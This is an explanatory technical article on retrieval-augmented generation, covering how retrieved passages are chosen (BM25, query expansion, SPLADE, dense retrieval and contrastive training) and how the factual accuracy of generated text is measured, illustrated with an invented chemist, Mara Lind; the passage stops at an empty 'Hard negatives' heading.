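# How the choice of retrieved passages affects the factual accuracy of generated text

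## Writing from retrieved passages, and how its accuracy is measured

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model writes its answer from passages that a search component has just fetched from a collection of documents, such as Wikipedia, a firm's internal manuals or a large part of the web. Chatbots that search before they answer use RAG, as do research agents that produce long reports with citations. RAG lets a model use documents that are private or newer than its training data, and it lets a reader check a statement against its source passage. The statement may still be false, because the search may fetch the wrong passages, the passages may contain errors, or the model may write something that is not in them.

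Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They connected a search component to a text-writing model with 400 million parameters, which is small by present standards.

### The pipeline

1. The developer cuts the documents of the collection into passages, the short stretches of text that the system will search and show. Lewis and colleagues cut a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words.
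2. Software builds an index of the passages, once, before any query arrives. Depending on the search method, the index records which words each passage contains or a list of numbers (a vector) that stands for its content.
3. A query comes in. The system may use the user's words as they are or have a language model rewrite them.
4. The retriever searches the whole collection and returns the passages that score best against the query. These form the candidate pool, often a hundred or a thousand passages.
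5. In many systems a ranker then reorders the pool or selects from it. A ranker can afford a slower and closer comparison because it handles so few passages.
6. The system places the top-k, the k highest-ranked passages, in the input of the generator together with the query, and the generator writes the text.

The organisers of the RAG track at TREC, a long-running evaluation of search systems by the US standards institute NIST, built a pipeline of this kind for participants who did not want to do their own searching. Two retrievers each returned 1,000 passages, the organisers merged the two lists, and language-model rankers reordered the merged list and kept 100 passages (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*).

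In newer systems the generator often runs the search itself, many times. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes seven such agents entered in the following year's track, which used a collection of about 922 million passages. The agents averaged between 12 and 34 searches per report. After each search, most agents marked which passages to keep, and the rest dropped out of their input. Each search still goes through the steps above, so passages have to be chosen a dozen times or more for one report.

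### What the generator already knows

A generator has absorbed a great deal from its training text before it receives any passage. Lewis and colleagues call this its parametric memory, because it sits in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The searchable collection is the non-parametric memory. One version of their system combines the two like this:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, z)$$

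Here x is the query, z is a passage and y is the generated text. The retriever computes p(z | x), the weight of a passage for this query. The generator computes p(y | x, z), the probability of the text given the query and the passage. Many later systems drop the weighted sum and put all k passages into one input, as in the algorithm in *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (Sunil, V and colleagues, 2026). In both designs, the generator's parameters influence every word.

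A correct answer is weak evidence that retrieval worked, because the generator may have answered from memory. Lewis and colleagues tested their system on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, it still answered correctly 11.8% of the time, while a system that could only copy answers from passages would have scored zero. In another test, the system had to mention the novel *The Sun Also Rises*. One passage had the most influence at the start of the title, but its influence then faded because the generator could finish the title from memory. Given only the words "The Sun" and no passages, the generator completed the title correctly.

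### A small example

Suppose a system has to write about an invented chemist, Mara Lind. The query is "Mara Lind birthplace spouse employer", and the generator can take three passages from a pool of six:

- **P1** "Mara Lind: birthplace, spouse, employer and more on the members' page."
- **P2** "Lind married the architect Tomas Reyes in 1994."
- **P3** "Tomas Reyes and Lind wed in 1994 in Porto."
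- **P4** "After her doctorate she joined the Harbour Institute as a chemist."
- **P5** "Mara Lynd was born in Oslo."
- **P6** "Lind was born in Tromsø."

The woman in P4 is Lind, and Mara Lynd in P5 is someone else. All six statements are true. P2, P3, P4 and P6 are gold passages, which contain evidence the answer needs. P1 and P5 are distractors, which look relevant, but P1 contains no answer and P5 could lead to a wrong one. Only two of the twenty possible sets of three passages supply all three facts. These are P4 and P6 with either P2 or P3.

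### Faithful text and accurate text

Text is faithful if the passages given to the generator support it, whether or not those passages are true. It is factually accurate if it is correct when checked against the world or a trusted reference, whatever was in the passages. All four combinations occur:

| | Factually accurate | Factually inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | Passage: "Canberra is the capital of Australia." Text: "Australia's capital is Canberra." | Passage: "Sydney is the capital of Australia." Text: "Australia's capital is Sydney." |
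| **Not faithful** | Passage: "Sydney is the capital of Australia." Text: "Australia's capital is Canberra." | Passage: "Canberra is the capital of Australia." Text: "Australia's capital is Sydney." |

In the top right cell, the generator has followed its passage, as most RAG systems require, and the error comes from the passage. In the bottom left cell, it has used what it learned in training instead of the passage, and its output is correct.

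The distinction goes back to work on automatic summaries. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators compare one-sentence summaries with 500 BBC articles and mark any text the article did not support. They separated intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material in the article, from extrinsic ones, which add material from elsewhere. More than 70% of the summaries contained a hallucination. Most were extrinsic, and over 90% of those were false. Some additions were correct, such as a summary that dated a London mayoral election to 2016 when the article gave no year. The models were small, so the 90% figure is a poor guide to current models, which store far more knowledge they could add.

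Researchers disagree about whether it is a fault to add a true statement that the passages do not support. Maynez and colleagues accept additions that are factual and improve the summary. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, count any unsupported statement as unfaithful, even if it is correct. They reason that if a customer asks whether a subscription includes priority support, the answer should come from the current policy document and not from something the model learned about another plan, and that an auditor who has only the documents should be able to check every claim. This strict rule suits a collection that is the authority on its subject better than it suits the open web, where any page may be wrong. *When Context Misleads* (2026) treats faithfulness to the passages and factual accuracy as a trade-off and proposes a method that decides, for each request, how far to rely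 on the user's prompt, the passages or the model's own memory.

Faithfulness is harder to judge in the Lind example if the generator receives P5, which contains the name "Lynd", and writes "Mara Lind was born in Oslo". The sentence is false, but a checker will pass it as faithful if it treats "Lynd" as a misprint, and reject it if it treats the two spellings as different names.

### False statements and omissions

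A text can be wrong by including something false or by leaving out something it needed. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, measure the two separately, and their definitions amount to this:

$$\text{fact precision} = \frac{\text{claims in the text that the evidence supports}}{\text{all claims in the text}}$$

$$\text{fact recall} = \frac{\text{required facts that the text covers}}{\text{all required facts}}$$

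Suppose one system writes only "Lind was born in Tromsø." Its fact precision is 1 and its fact recall is 1/3. Another writes "Lind was born in Oslo. She married the architect Tomas Reyes in 1994 and worked at the Harbour Institute as a chemist." Five of the six small claims in that text are true, so its precision is 5/6. It covers two of the three facts in the query, so its recall is 2/3. Which text is better depends on whether the reader minds missing facts or false ones more.

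Much of the older work reports only precision. *FActScore* (2023), which introduced a widely used measure, warns that a model can raise its score by declining to answer or by writing fewer facts. This matters for retrieval because a missing passage is at least as likely to make the text omit a fact as to make it state a false one.

Recall is harder to measure because somebody has to decide which facts are required. *FactCorrector* (2026) uses a shortcut, dividing the number of supported claims by a fixed number K and capping the result at 1. Any true claim counts, whether or not the query requires it, so with K set to three, a text with three true sentences about Porto would get full recall on the Lind query. Jafari and colleagues instead extract a list of facts from documents retrieved for the query and have a language model rate each fact for relevance and importance. The quality of the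 list therefore depends on how good that retrieval is.

Jafari and colleagues tested six models, all of them small or old by now, without giving them any passages. On prompts asking for biographies, precision ran from 6% to 14% and recall from 3% to 11%. The gap between precision and recall was wider on a mixed set of writing tasks, with precision at 20% to 33% and recall below 9%. They conclude that omission is the bigger weakness, but on their third dataset, LongFact, three of the six models had higher recall than precision. The very low precision figures may partly reflect the scoring, which counted a claim against a model if the retrieved documents did not mention it. Such claims were far more common than claims the documents contradicted, and some were presumably true.

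### How evaluators check a text

The most common method splits the text into claims and tests each one. FActScore breaks a text into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and reports the share that a reference source supports. *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists the method's assumptions: support is never debatable, every fact matters equally, and the reference does not contradict itself. How the text is split also affects the score. If a checker treats "married the architect Tomas Reyes in 1994" and "worked at the Harbour Institute as a chemist" as one claim each, the longer Lind text has three claims instead of six, and its precision drops from 5/6 to 2/3.

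Yu and colleagues check each claim against the passages and label it entailed (the passages support it), contradicted, or baseless (the passages contain nothing on it). The baseless label is necessary because a score that counts only contradictions can be near perfect even when the generator had no passages, as *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports. Yu and colleagues' checker reads the passages first in small overlapping pieces and then whole. In their worked example, an answer about a free trial states that verified new users can get one seven-day extension. No single piece supports this, and the checker finds support only when it combines three sentences from different places.

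In a set of 408 answers, about 85% of those the checker flagged contained an unfaithful claim, and the checker missed 28% of the answers that had one. The human labels used to calculate such figures are also unreliable. When two reviewers rechecked these 408 answers, the number of marked errors rose from 86 to 865.

A second method compares answers to questions. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, reasoned that if a text is consistent with its source, both should yield similar answers to the same questions. *TRUE* (2022) describes the usual steps. A program picks a phrase in the generated text and writes a question to which that phrase is the answer. Another program answers the question from the source, and the evaluator compares the two answers. If a text gives 1992 as the year Lind married, the error is revealed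 when the question "When did Lind marry?" yields 1992 from the text and 1994 from P2.

Questions drawn from the generated text cannot reveal what it omits, so *QuestEval* (2021) also draws questions from the source and tries to answer them from that text, allowing "unanswerable" as an answer. For example, "Where was Lind born?", drawn from P6, is unanswerable if the text omits her birthplace. Because a source contains many details that nobody asked for, QuestEval gives more weight to questions whose answers a good summary should contain.

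Evaluators of long reports more often count nuggets, the pieces of information that a good answer should contain. In the 2025 TREC track, language models and NIST's assessors drew up nuggets from the relevant documents and labelled each one "vital" or "okay". The main score was strict vital recall, the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports. When people judged which nuggets each answer contained, the best run scored 0.39. A language model using the same nuggets scored that run at 0.48 and raised another from 0.37 to 0.50, so it was more lenient than the human judges.

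In 2026 the highest score for vital items was 0.892 (median 0.716) on one batch of 17 topics and 0.729 (median 0.488) on a batch of 25 with nuggets written by people. These scores are not directly comparable with the previous year's, because the collection had changed, answers could run to 1,024 words instead of 400, and a language model did the matching. Zendel and colleagues also found that longer answers tended to cover more, and that people do not always prefer the answers with higher coverage. On the first batch, human assessors compared two systems and preferred the one that covered fewer vital items (0.853 against 0.892) on 13 of the 17 topics. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) raises a more fundamental objection, that a flat list of facts cannot represent their order or grouping, and an answer may depend on both. This objection also applies to claim-splitting.

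Citation checks test whether the passage cited after a sentence supports that sentence. TREC gives 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Upadhyay and colleagues give the example of a three-sentence answer in which one sentence has a partially supporting citation, one has a fully supporting citation, and one has no citation. Weighted precision is the average score per citation, here (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. Weighted recall is the average score per sentence, here (0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.5. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026) points out that a system can raise one score at the expense of the other. In this example, deleting the partially supporting citation raises precision to 1 and lowers recall to 1/3 without changing the answer's text.

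*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) compared automatic citation checks with human labels and found that they agreed 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. The checking model used at the time could not detect partial support, so it marked too many citations as irrelevant. Even a perfect citation check measures only whether a sentence is faithful to the passage it cites, so a sentence that accurately reports a false passage gets full marks.

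In *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*, Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023) take a true sentence from a corpus and have a model write three false variants, for instance with 1987 in place of 1985. They then test whether the language model gives the true version the highest probability per token, which avoids the need to judge free text. The evaluator can therefore choose which facts to test, including rare ones that a model would seldom generate unprompted. Adding a simple retriever raised the scores of the models they tested. However, the scores only reflect how probable a model rates the given statements, so they do not show whether a finished report is correct or complete.

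### Measuring the retrieval by itself

Evaluators also score the list of passages before any text exists. Recall@k is the share of the wanted passages that appear among the top k:

$$\text{Recall@}k = \frac{\text{wanted passages among the top } k}{\text{all wanted passages}}$$

The Lind example has four gold passages, so a ranking that begins P2, P4, P1 has a Recall@3 of 2/4. A ranking that begins P1, P2, P4 has the same Recall@3, although it puts a useless passage first.

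Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, takes the order into account. Each passage has a relevance grade, and the measure divides the grade by a number that grows with the passage's position in the list:

$$\text{DCG@}k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\text{rel}_i}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \text{nDCG@}k = \frac{\text{DCG@}k}{\text{DCG@}k \text{ of the best possible order}}$$

If gold passages have a grade of 1 and the others 0, the list P2, P4, P1 has a DCG@3 of 1 + 0.63 + 0 = 1.63. The best possible list has three gold passages and a DCG@3 of 2.13, so the first list's nDCG@3 is 1.63 / 2.13 = 0.77. The list P1, P2, P4 has an nDCG@3 of 0.53.

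nDCG and recall can rank real systems differently. In the 2025 TREC track, one run scored higher than another on nDCG@30 (0.669 to 0.646) but lower on Recall@100 (0.173 to 0.235). It had better passages near the top of its list but fewer relevant ones in the first hundred. Assessors graded passages from 0 to 4 according to how many parts of the request they addressed.

These grades apply to each passage separately, so neither measure accounts for repetition between passages. The selections P2, P3, P4 and P2, P4, P6 both have a Recall@3 of 0.75 and an nDCG@3 of 1, even though P2, P3 and P4 state the marriage twice and omit the birthplace.

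## Keyword matching: how it scores passages and what it misses

Keyword retrieval, also called sparse or lexical retrieval, scores a passage by the words it shares with the query. It uses an index, like the one at the back of a book, that lists the passages containing each word and how often the word appears in them. For the query "Mara Lind birthplace spouse employer", the software looks up the lists for the five words, adds a weight for each match and sorts the passages by their totals. Word order doesn't affect the score in the standard methods, and a passage that contains none of the five words gets no score.

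### Tf-idf

The simplest keyword score is the number of query words a passage contains, but it counts a match on "the" as much as a match on "Tromsø". *A statistical interpretation of term specificity and its application in retrieval* (Spärck Jones, 1972) tested deleting common words on three collections of 200 to 797 documents. Deleting them lowered the highest recall a search could reach by at least 30%, and on one collection from 75% to 25%, because about half the words in a typical request were very common.

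She therefore kept the common words but gave them less weight. In the collection of 200 documents, a word found in 90 of them had a weight of 2, and a word found in three had a weight of 7. This weighting improved results on all three collections, by as much as any other method known at the time, including carefully constructed thesauri.

Her weight became known as inverse document frequency, or idf. If the collection has N passages and n of them contain the word t, the usual form is:

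$$\text{idf}(t) = \log \frac{N}{n_t}$$

The reason for the logarithm, as Robertson, in *Understanding Inverse Document Frequency*, explains, is that search software adds up the weights of the matching words. The fraction n/N estimates the chance that a random passage contains a word. If words occurred independently of each other, the chance that a random passage contains both "Mara" and "Lind" would be the product of the two chances, and logarithms turn that product into a sum:

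$$-\log\big(P(\text{Mara}) \cdot P(\text{Lind})\big) = \text{idf}(\text{Mara}) + \text{idf}(\text{Lind})$$

A high total therefore means that the matches together would be unlikely by chance. The sum is an approximation because words do not occur independently. For example, "Mara" and "Lind" appear together more often than they would by chance.

Tf-idf multiplies this weight by the term frequency, tf, which is the number of times the word occurs in the passage d:

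$$\text{score}(q, d) = \sum_{t \in q} \text{tf}(t, d) \cdot \log \frac{N}{n_t}$$

If the six passages about Lind are the whole collection, "spouse" occurs in one passage and has a weight of ln 6 = 1.79, while "Lind" occurs in four and has a weight of ln(6/4) = 0.41. P1 contains all five query words and scores 6.88. P5 matches only on "Mara" and scores 1.10. P2, P3 and P6 match only on "Lind" and score 0.41 each.

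### BM25

Tf-idf has two further weaknesses. A passage that repeats a word ten times gets ten times the credit, and a long passage has more chances to match than a short one. BM25 (the letters stand for "best matching") corrects both. Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, trace its development over about thirty years. In a common current form it is:

$$\text{score}(q, d) = \sum_{t \in q} \text{idf}(t) \cdot \frac{\text{tf}(t,d)}{\text{tf}(t,d) + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\dfrac{|d|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

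$$\text{idf}(t) = \ln\left(1 + \frac{N - n_t + 0.5}{n_t + 0.5}\right)$$

Here |d| is the length of the passage in words and avgdl is the average passage length in the collection. Some versions also multiply the fraction by k₁ + 1, which scales every score equally and leaves the ranking unchanged.

The idf part still gives rare words more weight, but it compares the number of passages that lack the word with the number that contain it. The version in Robertson and Zaragoza omits the "1 +", so its weight is negative for any word that occurs in more than half the collection. In the Lind example, "Lind" occurs in four of the six passages and would have a weight of −0.59. P6, which has the birthplace, would then rank below a passage with no query words.

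The fraction handles repetition. In a passage of average length with k₁ = 1.2, one occurrence of a word contributes 0.45 of its idf, two contribute 0.63, three contribute 0.71 and ten contribute 0.89. The share approaches 1 but never reaches it. The curve comes from a theory in which a document either is or is not about the concept that a word denotes. Repeating the word makes it more certain that the document is about the concept, but only up to a limit. As a result, two equally rare query words that occur once each add slightly more to the score than one of them occurring ten times. The parameter k₁ sets how quickly the curve flattens. At zero, only the presence of a word matters, and at very high values the formula behaves almost like tf-idf.

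The expression in brackets corrects for document length. Dividing word counts by length makes sense when a document is long because its author is wordy, but it unfairly penalises a document that is long because it covers more material. Real collections contain both kinds, so the parameter b sets a compromise between no correction (b = 0) and full correction (b = 1).

The theory does not determine the value of either parameter. Robertson and Zaragoza report that b between 0.5 and 0.8 and k₁ between 1.2 and 2 work reasonably well in many circumstances, though the best values vary with the documents and queries. When all passages are the same length, as with the 100-word pieces of Wikipedia in the first RAG system, b has no effect because every passage has the average length.

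### The Lind query, scored

The six passages have 50 words in all, so the average length is 8.33. With N = 6, the idf is 1.54 for "birthplace", "spouse" and "employer", 1.03 for "Mara" and 0.44 for "Lind". No query word occurs twice in the same passage, so a single fraction applies to all the matches in a passage. For P1, which has 11 words, k₁ = 1.2 and b = 0.75 give:

$$\frac{1}{1 + 1.2\,(0.25 + 0.75 \times 11/8.33)} = \frac{1}{2.488} = 0.402$$

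| Passage | Words | Query words it contains | Sum of idf | Fraction | BM25 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 (members' page) | 11 | all five | 6.09 | 0.402 | 2.45 |
| P5 (Lynd, born in Oslo) | 6 | Mara | 1.03 | 0.513 | 0.53 |
| P6 (born in Tromsø) | 5 | Lind | 0.44 | 0.543 | 0.24 |
| P2 (married Reyes) | 8 | Lind | 0.44 | 0.462 | 0.20 |
| P3 (Reyes and Lind wed) | 9 | Lind | 0.44 | 0.440 | 0.19 |
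| P4 (Harbour Institute) | 11 | none | 0 | – | 0 |

The generator gets P1, P5 and P6. P1 contains all the query words but none of the facts, P5 is about a namesake, and P6 is useful. Recall@3 is 0.25 and nDCG@3 is 0.23.

P6 ranks as high as it does only because it is short, since P2 and P3 match on the same word. If P6 read "Lind was born in 1961 in Tromsø, in northern Norway", P2 would rank third, and Oslo would be the only birthplace in the generator's input.

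P4 ranks last here, but the software would not retrieve it at all, because it scores only passages on the lists for the query words. P4 would be missing from a candidate pool of any size, so no ranker could add it to the results.

The best answer a generator could write from these three passages is "Lind was born in Tromsø. The passages do not name her spouse or employer." A less careful generator could write "Mara Lind was born in Oslo", because P5 has the first name and P6 does not. It might also invent a husband and an employer, because P1 implies that both exist and nothing in the input contradicts a guess.

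### Vocabulary mismatch

Most of this failure comes from vocabulary mismatch, where the query and the passage express the same thing in different words. P2 has "married" and P3 has "wed" where the query has "spouse". P4 paraphrases employment as joining an institute as a chemist and refers to Lind only as "she". P6 expresses the fact with "was born in", while the query names the relation, "birthplace". This last kind of mismatch favours pages like P1, because forms, menus and tables of contents are full of words such as "birthplace" and "employer", while sentences that give somebody's birthplace seldom contain the word.

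Robertson and Zaragoza derive BM25 by assuming that words outside the query have no connection with relevance, so the formula needs only the query words. They defend this as the neutral assumption when nothing links a word to the query. It is plainly wrong for "born" and "birthplace", but the formula includes no information about English that could correct it.

*The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication* (Furnas, Landauer and colleagues, 1987) is the classic study of how much people's word choices vary. People spontaneously chose words for things in five domains, and in every domain the probability that two people favoured the same word was below 0.20. For computer commands, it ranged from 0.07 to 0.18, according to *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* (Brennan, 1996). Even 20 synonyms for a single command raised the chance of a match to only about 80%.

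*Statistical Semantics* (Furnas, Landauer and colleagues, 1983), an earlier report by the same group, describes such experiments. In one, 48 secretarial and high-school students wrote instructions for a typist to make corrections marked on a text. Two people used the same main verb for a correction only 8% of the time. Even the same person, given the same sort of correction twice, repeated the verb only 34% of the time. In another experiment, cooks chose index words for 188 recipes, and the eight experts among them used 303 different words.

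These figures overstate the problem for passage retrieval in one respect. They concern a single word for a single thing, whereas a query has several words and a passage may have a hundred, so at least one match is likely. The remaining problem is ranking. In the Lind example, four of the six passages contain her surname, which is enough to make them candidates, but the words for what the user wants to know don't help rank the right ones first.

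People in conversation largely solve the problem by adopting each other's words. In Brennan's experiments, people in two different conversations chose the same term for an object only 10% of the time, but partners who had settled on a term tended to keep it, even when a simpler one would have worked. A searcher and the author of a document don't talk to each other, but an agent that searches repeatedly can get some of the same benefit, because after reading P2 it can put "married" in its next query.

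The reverse problem is that one word can have several meanings, or several people can share a name. A passage about a different Lind would score as well as one about the chemist.

### Rare names, codes and version numbers

Exact matching works best when the searcher and the author must use the same term. A part number, an error code or a drug's registered name has one standard form, so mismatch hardly arises, and its rarity gives it a very high weight. In a collection of 21 million passages, a code that occurs in three of them has an idf of 15.6, nearly seven times the 2.3 of a word that occurs in a tenth of the passages. This is an extreme case of Spärck Jones's argument about rare words, although her own collections had fewer than a thousand documents.

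Keyword matching also helps distinguish between software versions. The manuals for versions 3.11 and 3.12 of a program may be almost identical, and the version number may be the only difference between the right passage and the wrong one. A keyword retriever treats "3.11" and "3.12" as different words and gives no partial credit for their similarity. Such material is one plausible reason BM25 still performs best on some large collections of company documents.

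The same strictness causes failures. If a user types "Lynd" instead of "Lind", passages about the chemist get no credit for the surname. The result also depends on how the software splits text into words. If it splits "3.12" into "3" and "12", much of the advantage of exact matching disappears.

### Stemming and titles

Several fixes keep the word index but change the words that go into it or into the query. The oldest is stemming, which reduces words to a common stem, so that "library" and "libraries" both become "librar-". Spärck Jones's collections already used such stems. Stemming handles mismatches of grammatical form, so a query with "employer" would match a passage with "employed". It does not match "birthplace" with "born" or "spouse" with "wed", and it leaves the ranking of the six Lind passages unchanged. It can also merge words that are only loosely related, as when a widely used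 English stemmer reduces both "university" and "universe" to "univers".

A page's title can supply the name that a passage replaces with a pronoun. BM25F, an extension of BM25 that Robertson and Zaragoza describe, treats a document as several fields, such as title, abstract and body, and gives each a weight. In the simple form of BM25F, a title weight of 5 has the same effect as repeating the title five times in the text. If P4 came from a page headed "Mara Lind" and the index stored that heading with each passage, P4 would match on both names even though its own text has only "she". This fails when the pronoun refers to someone else, because a sentence on the same page about where Lind's sister worked would also match on Lind's name.

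### Query expansion

Query expansion adds words to the query. If the user or an assessor has marked some passages as relevant, the software can take new words from those. Robertson and Zaragoza give the weight of a candidate word as:

$$w_t = \log \frac{(r + 0.5)(N - R - n_t + r + 0.5)}{(n_t - r + 0.5)(R - r + 0.5)}$$

R is the number of passages marked relevant, and r is the number of those that contain the word. When no passages have been judged, R and r are zero and the formula reduces to BM25's idf without the added 1. The software ranks candidate words by r times this weight and adds perhaps the top ten to the query.

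Suppose a user marks P2 and P6. "Married" has a weight of ln 9 = 2.20, while "born" has only 0.85 because it also occurs in P5, which the user did not mark. But "architect" has the same weight as "married". The weights don't distinguish a word for the relation from a detail about the husband, so Robertson and Zaragoza advise caution in adding words.

Usually nobody has marked which results are relevant, so blind feedback runs the original query, assumes that the top five or ten results are relevant, and takes candidate words from them. This improves results on average but tends to fail on difficult queries, such as the Lind query, where the first results are poor. If the software assumed that the top two results, P1 and P5, were relevant, its candidate words would include "members", "page", "Lynd", "born" and "Oslo". Of these, only "born" would raise P6's score, and it would raise P5's as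 well.

A language model can supply related words from its general knowledge of English, without any first search. Adding "born", "married" and "joined" to the Lind query changes the scores as follows:

| Passage | Original query | Three words added | Three words in place of "birthplace spouse employer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 2.45 | 2.45 | 0.59 |
| P5 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| P2 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
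| P6 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| P4 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| P3 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Adding the words gives P4 a score, but the top three are P1, P5 and P2, so the generator now receives the fact about the marriage but no longer receives the birthplace, Tromsø. Replacing the relation words works better. P1 falls to fifth place, and the top three become P5, P2 and P6, which supply two of the three facts, although the namesake now ranks first. P4's score would also mean little in a real collection, because many passages would contain "joined" and nothing in P4 connects it with Lind.

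Expansion can also distort the ranking, because BM25 adds up the scores of the query words as if each were separate evidence. If the query contains "spouse", "husband", "married" and "wed", BM25 counts one idea four times, and a passage about anyone's wedding could outrank one about Lind's birthplace.

### Learned sparse retrieval

Learned sparse retrieval uses a neural network to decide which words should represent a text and how much each should count. The best-known system is SPLADE, which dates from 2021. It builds on a language model trained to fill in missing words. For each position i in a text, that model gives a score s to every entry j in a vocabulary of about 30,000 words and word pieces, according to how well the entry would fit there. The second version of SPLADE turns these scores into one weight per entry:

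$$w_j = \max_i \; \log\big(1 + \max(0, s_{ij})\big)$$

The logarithm dampens high scores, much as saturation does in BM25. Training rewards the network for ranking relevant passages above irrelevant ones and penalises it for using many entries, so most weights end up at zero. This lets the system store the weights in the same kind of index that BM25 uses. A passage's score is the sum, over all entries, of the entry's weight in the query times its weight in the passage.

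SPLADE lets a passage match on words it does not contain. For P2, it might give weight to "spouse", "husband" and "wife" as well as "married", and for P6 to "birthplace" and "birth". Query expansion has to derive such words from a short query, while SPLADE can use the whole passage as context when weighting each word. By 2022, some versions ran about as fast as BM25 and ranked as well as the strongest neural rankers of the time on data similar to their training data.

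Several of the difficulties in the Lind example remain. P1 still contains every query word. P4 might gain weight for "employer" and "work", but nothing in its text would lead the network to add "Lind". Matching on rare names and codes can be less reliable than under BM25. Few of them are in the vocabulary, so the system splits them into pieces, many of which also appear in other names and codes. The network also learns which words are related during training, so it cannot connect a firm's internal abbreviations with the terms they stand for if they were absent from the training data.

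## Dense retrieval: how contrastive training captures meaning, and where it errs

Dense retrieval, also called semantic retrieval, scores a passage by how close its meaning is to the query's. A neural network converts each text into an embedding, a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers. Training moves a question's vector towards those of passages that answer it, so a query with "spouse" can match a passage with "married". Every passage has a vector and therefore gets a score, even P4, which shares no word with the Lind query.

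### Two encoders and a dot product

The standard design has one encoder for queries and one for passages, though both can be the same network. The score is the dot product of the two vectors:

$$\text{sim}(q, p) = E_Q(q) \cdot E_P(p) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} E_Q(q)_i \, E_P(p)_i$$

Here d is the number of dimensions in each vector. With two dimensions, a query at (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.96 with a passage at (0.6, 0.8) and 0.28 with one at (0.8, −0.6). Many models scale every vector to length 1, which makes the dot product of two vectors equal to the cosine of the angle between them.

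The system compares the query with a passage only in this last step, so it can encode the whole collection before any query arrives. It then encodes each query once and looks for the passage vectors with the highest dot products, which is called nearest-neighbour search. Large systems usually search approximately. One common index links each vector to its near neighbours, and the search follows the links towards higher scores. This is fast, but it occasionally misses a passage that a full comparison would find.

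Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) measured the speed of dense retrieval over 21 million passages in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*. Their server handled 995 questions a second, while BM25 handled about 24 a second on each processor thread. But computing the vectors took 8.8 hours on eight graphics processors and building the index another 8.5 hours, compared with half an hour for a keyword index.

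A cross-encoder cannot do this computation in advance because it processes the query and one passage together. Every word of the query can therefore affect how the network represents every word of the passage. This usually makes it more accurate, but each pair needs a full pass through the network, so systems use it only as a ranker.

Late interaction, which the ColBERT model introduced in 2020, is a compromise. It stores one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) and adds up the best match for each query token:

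$$\text{score}(q, p) = \sum_{i} \max_{j} \; q_i \cdot p_j$$

For P2, the vectors for "spouse" and "Lind" would probably best match those for "married" and "Lind", respectively. The drawbacks are slower scoring and storage that grows with the number of tokens, as *NeoMME* (2026) notes.

### Contrastive training

Contrastive training starts from a pretrained language model and a set of questions, each with a passage that answers it (the positive). For each question q, it compares the positive p⁺ with other passages p⁻ (the negatives):

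$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(q, p^+)}}{e^{\text{sim}(q, p^+)} + \sum_{p^-} e^{\text{sim}(q, p^-)}}$$

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right passage. The loss is near 0 when this probability is near 1 and grows as the probability falls.

The cheapest negatives are the passages that belong to the other questions in the same training batch. A batch of 128 questions with 128 passages gives 128 × 128 scores from only 256 encoded texts. Suppose a batch has three pairs, with these invented scores:

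| | "Haddad joined the observatory as a technician." | "Duarte married a violinist in 1987." | "Reiner was born in Graz." |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Who is Omar Haddad's employer?" | **4** | 2 | 1 |
| "Who is Ines Duarte's spouse?" | 1 | **3** | 2 |
| "What is Paul Reiner's birthplace?" | 2 | 3 | **2** |

The positives are in bold. For the first question, the probability of the right passage is

$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + e^2 + e^1} = \frac{54.6}{64.7} = 0.84$$

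and the loss is −ln 0.84 = 0.17. The second question has a probability of 0.67 and a loss of 0.41. The third has a probability of 0.21 and a loss of 1.55, because the marriage passage outscores the right one. The average loss is 0.71.

Training then adjusts both encoders to reduce the loss. The size of the push on each score depends on the probabilities. For the third question, the Graz passage's score gets an upward push of 0.79, while the marriage and observatory passages' scores get downward pushes of 0.58 and 0.21. If the Graz passage's score rises from 2 to 4 and the others stay the same, the loss for that question falls to 0.41 and the average loss to 0.33.

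The question and passage in each pair of this batch share only a surname. Any one surname occurs in few training pairs, but "birthplace" often appears in questions whose passages contain "born in", and "employer" in questions whose passages contain "joined" or "worked at". Representing those expressions similarly lowers the loss across many batches. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?", whose answer is in a passage about an actor who played "the villain Sauron".

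Dense retrieval can find P4 this way, by matching "joined the Harbour Institute" with "employer". P4 still doesn't name Lind, and the remedy is again to add the page title, which Karpukhin and colleagues put in front of each passage before encoding it.

Models that use cosines usually divide each score by a small number called the temperature, as in the loss in *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026). A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so without the division the right passage's term in the fraction could be at most e² ≈ 7.4 times as large as a wrong passage's. At a temperature of 0.05, a cosine difference of 0.1 gives the same ratio.

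### Hard negatives

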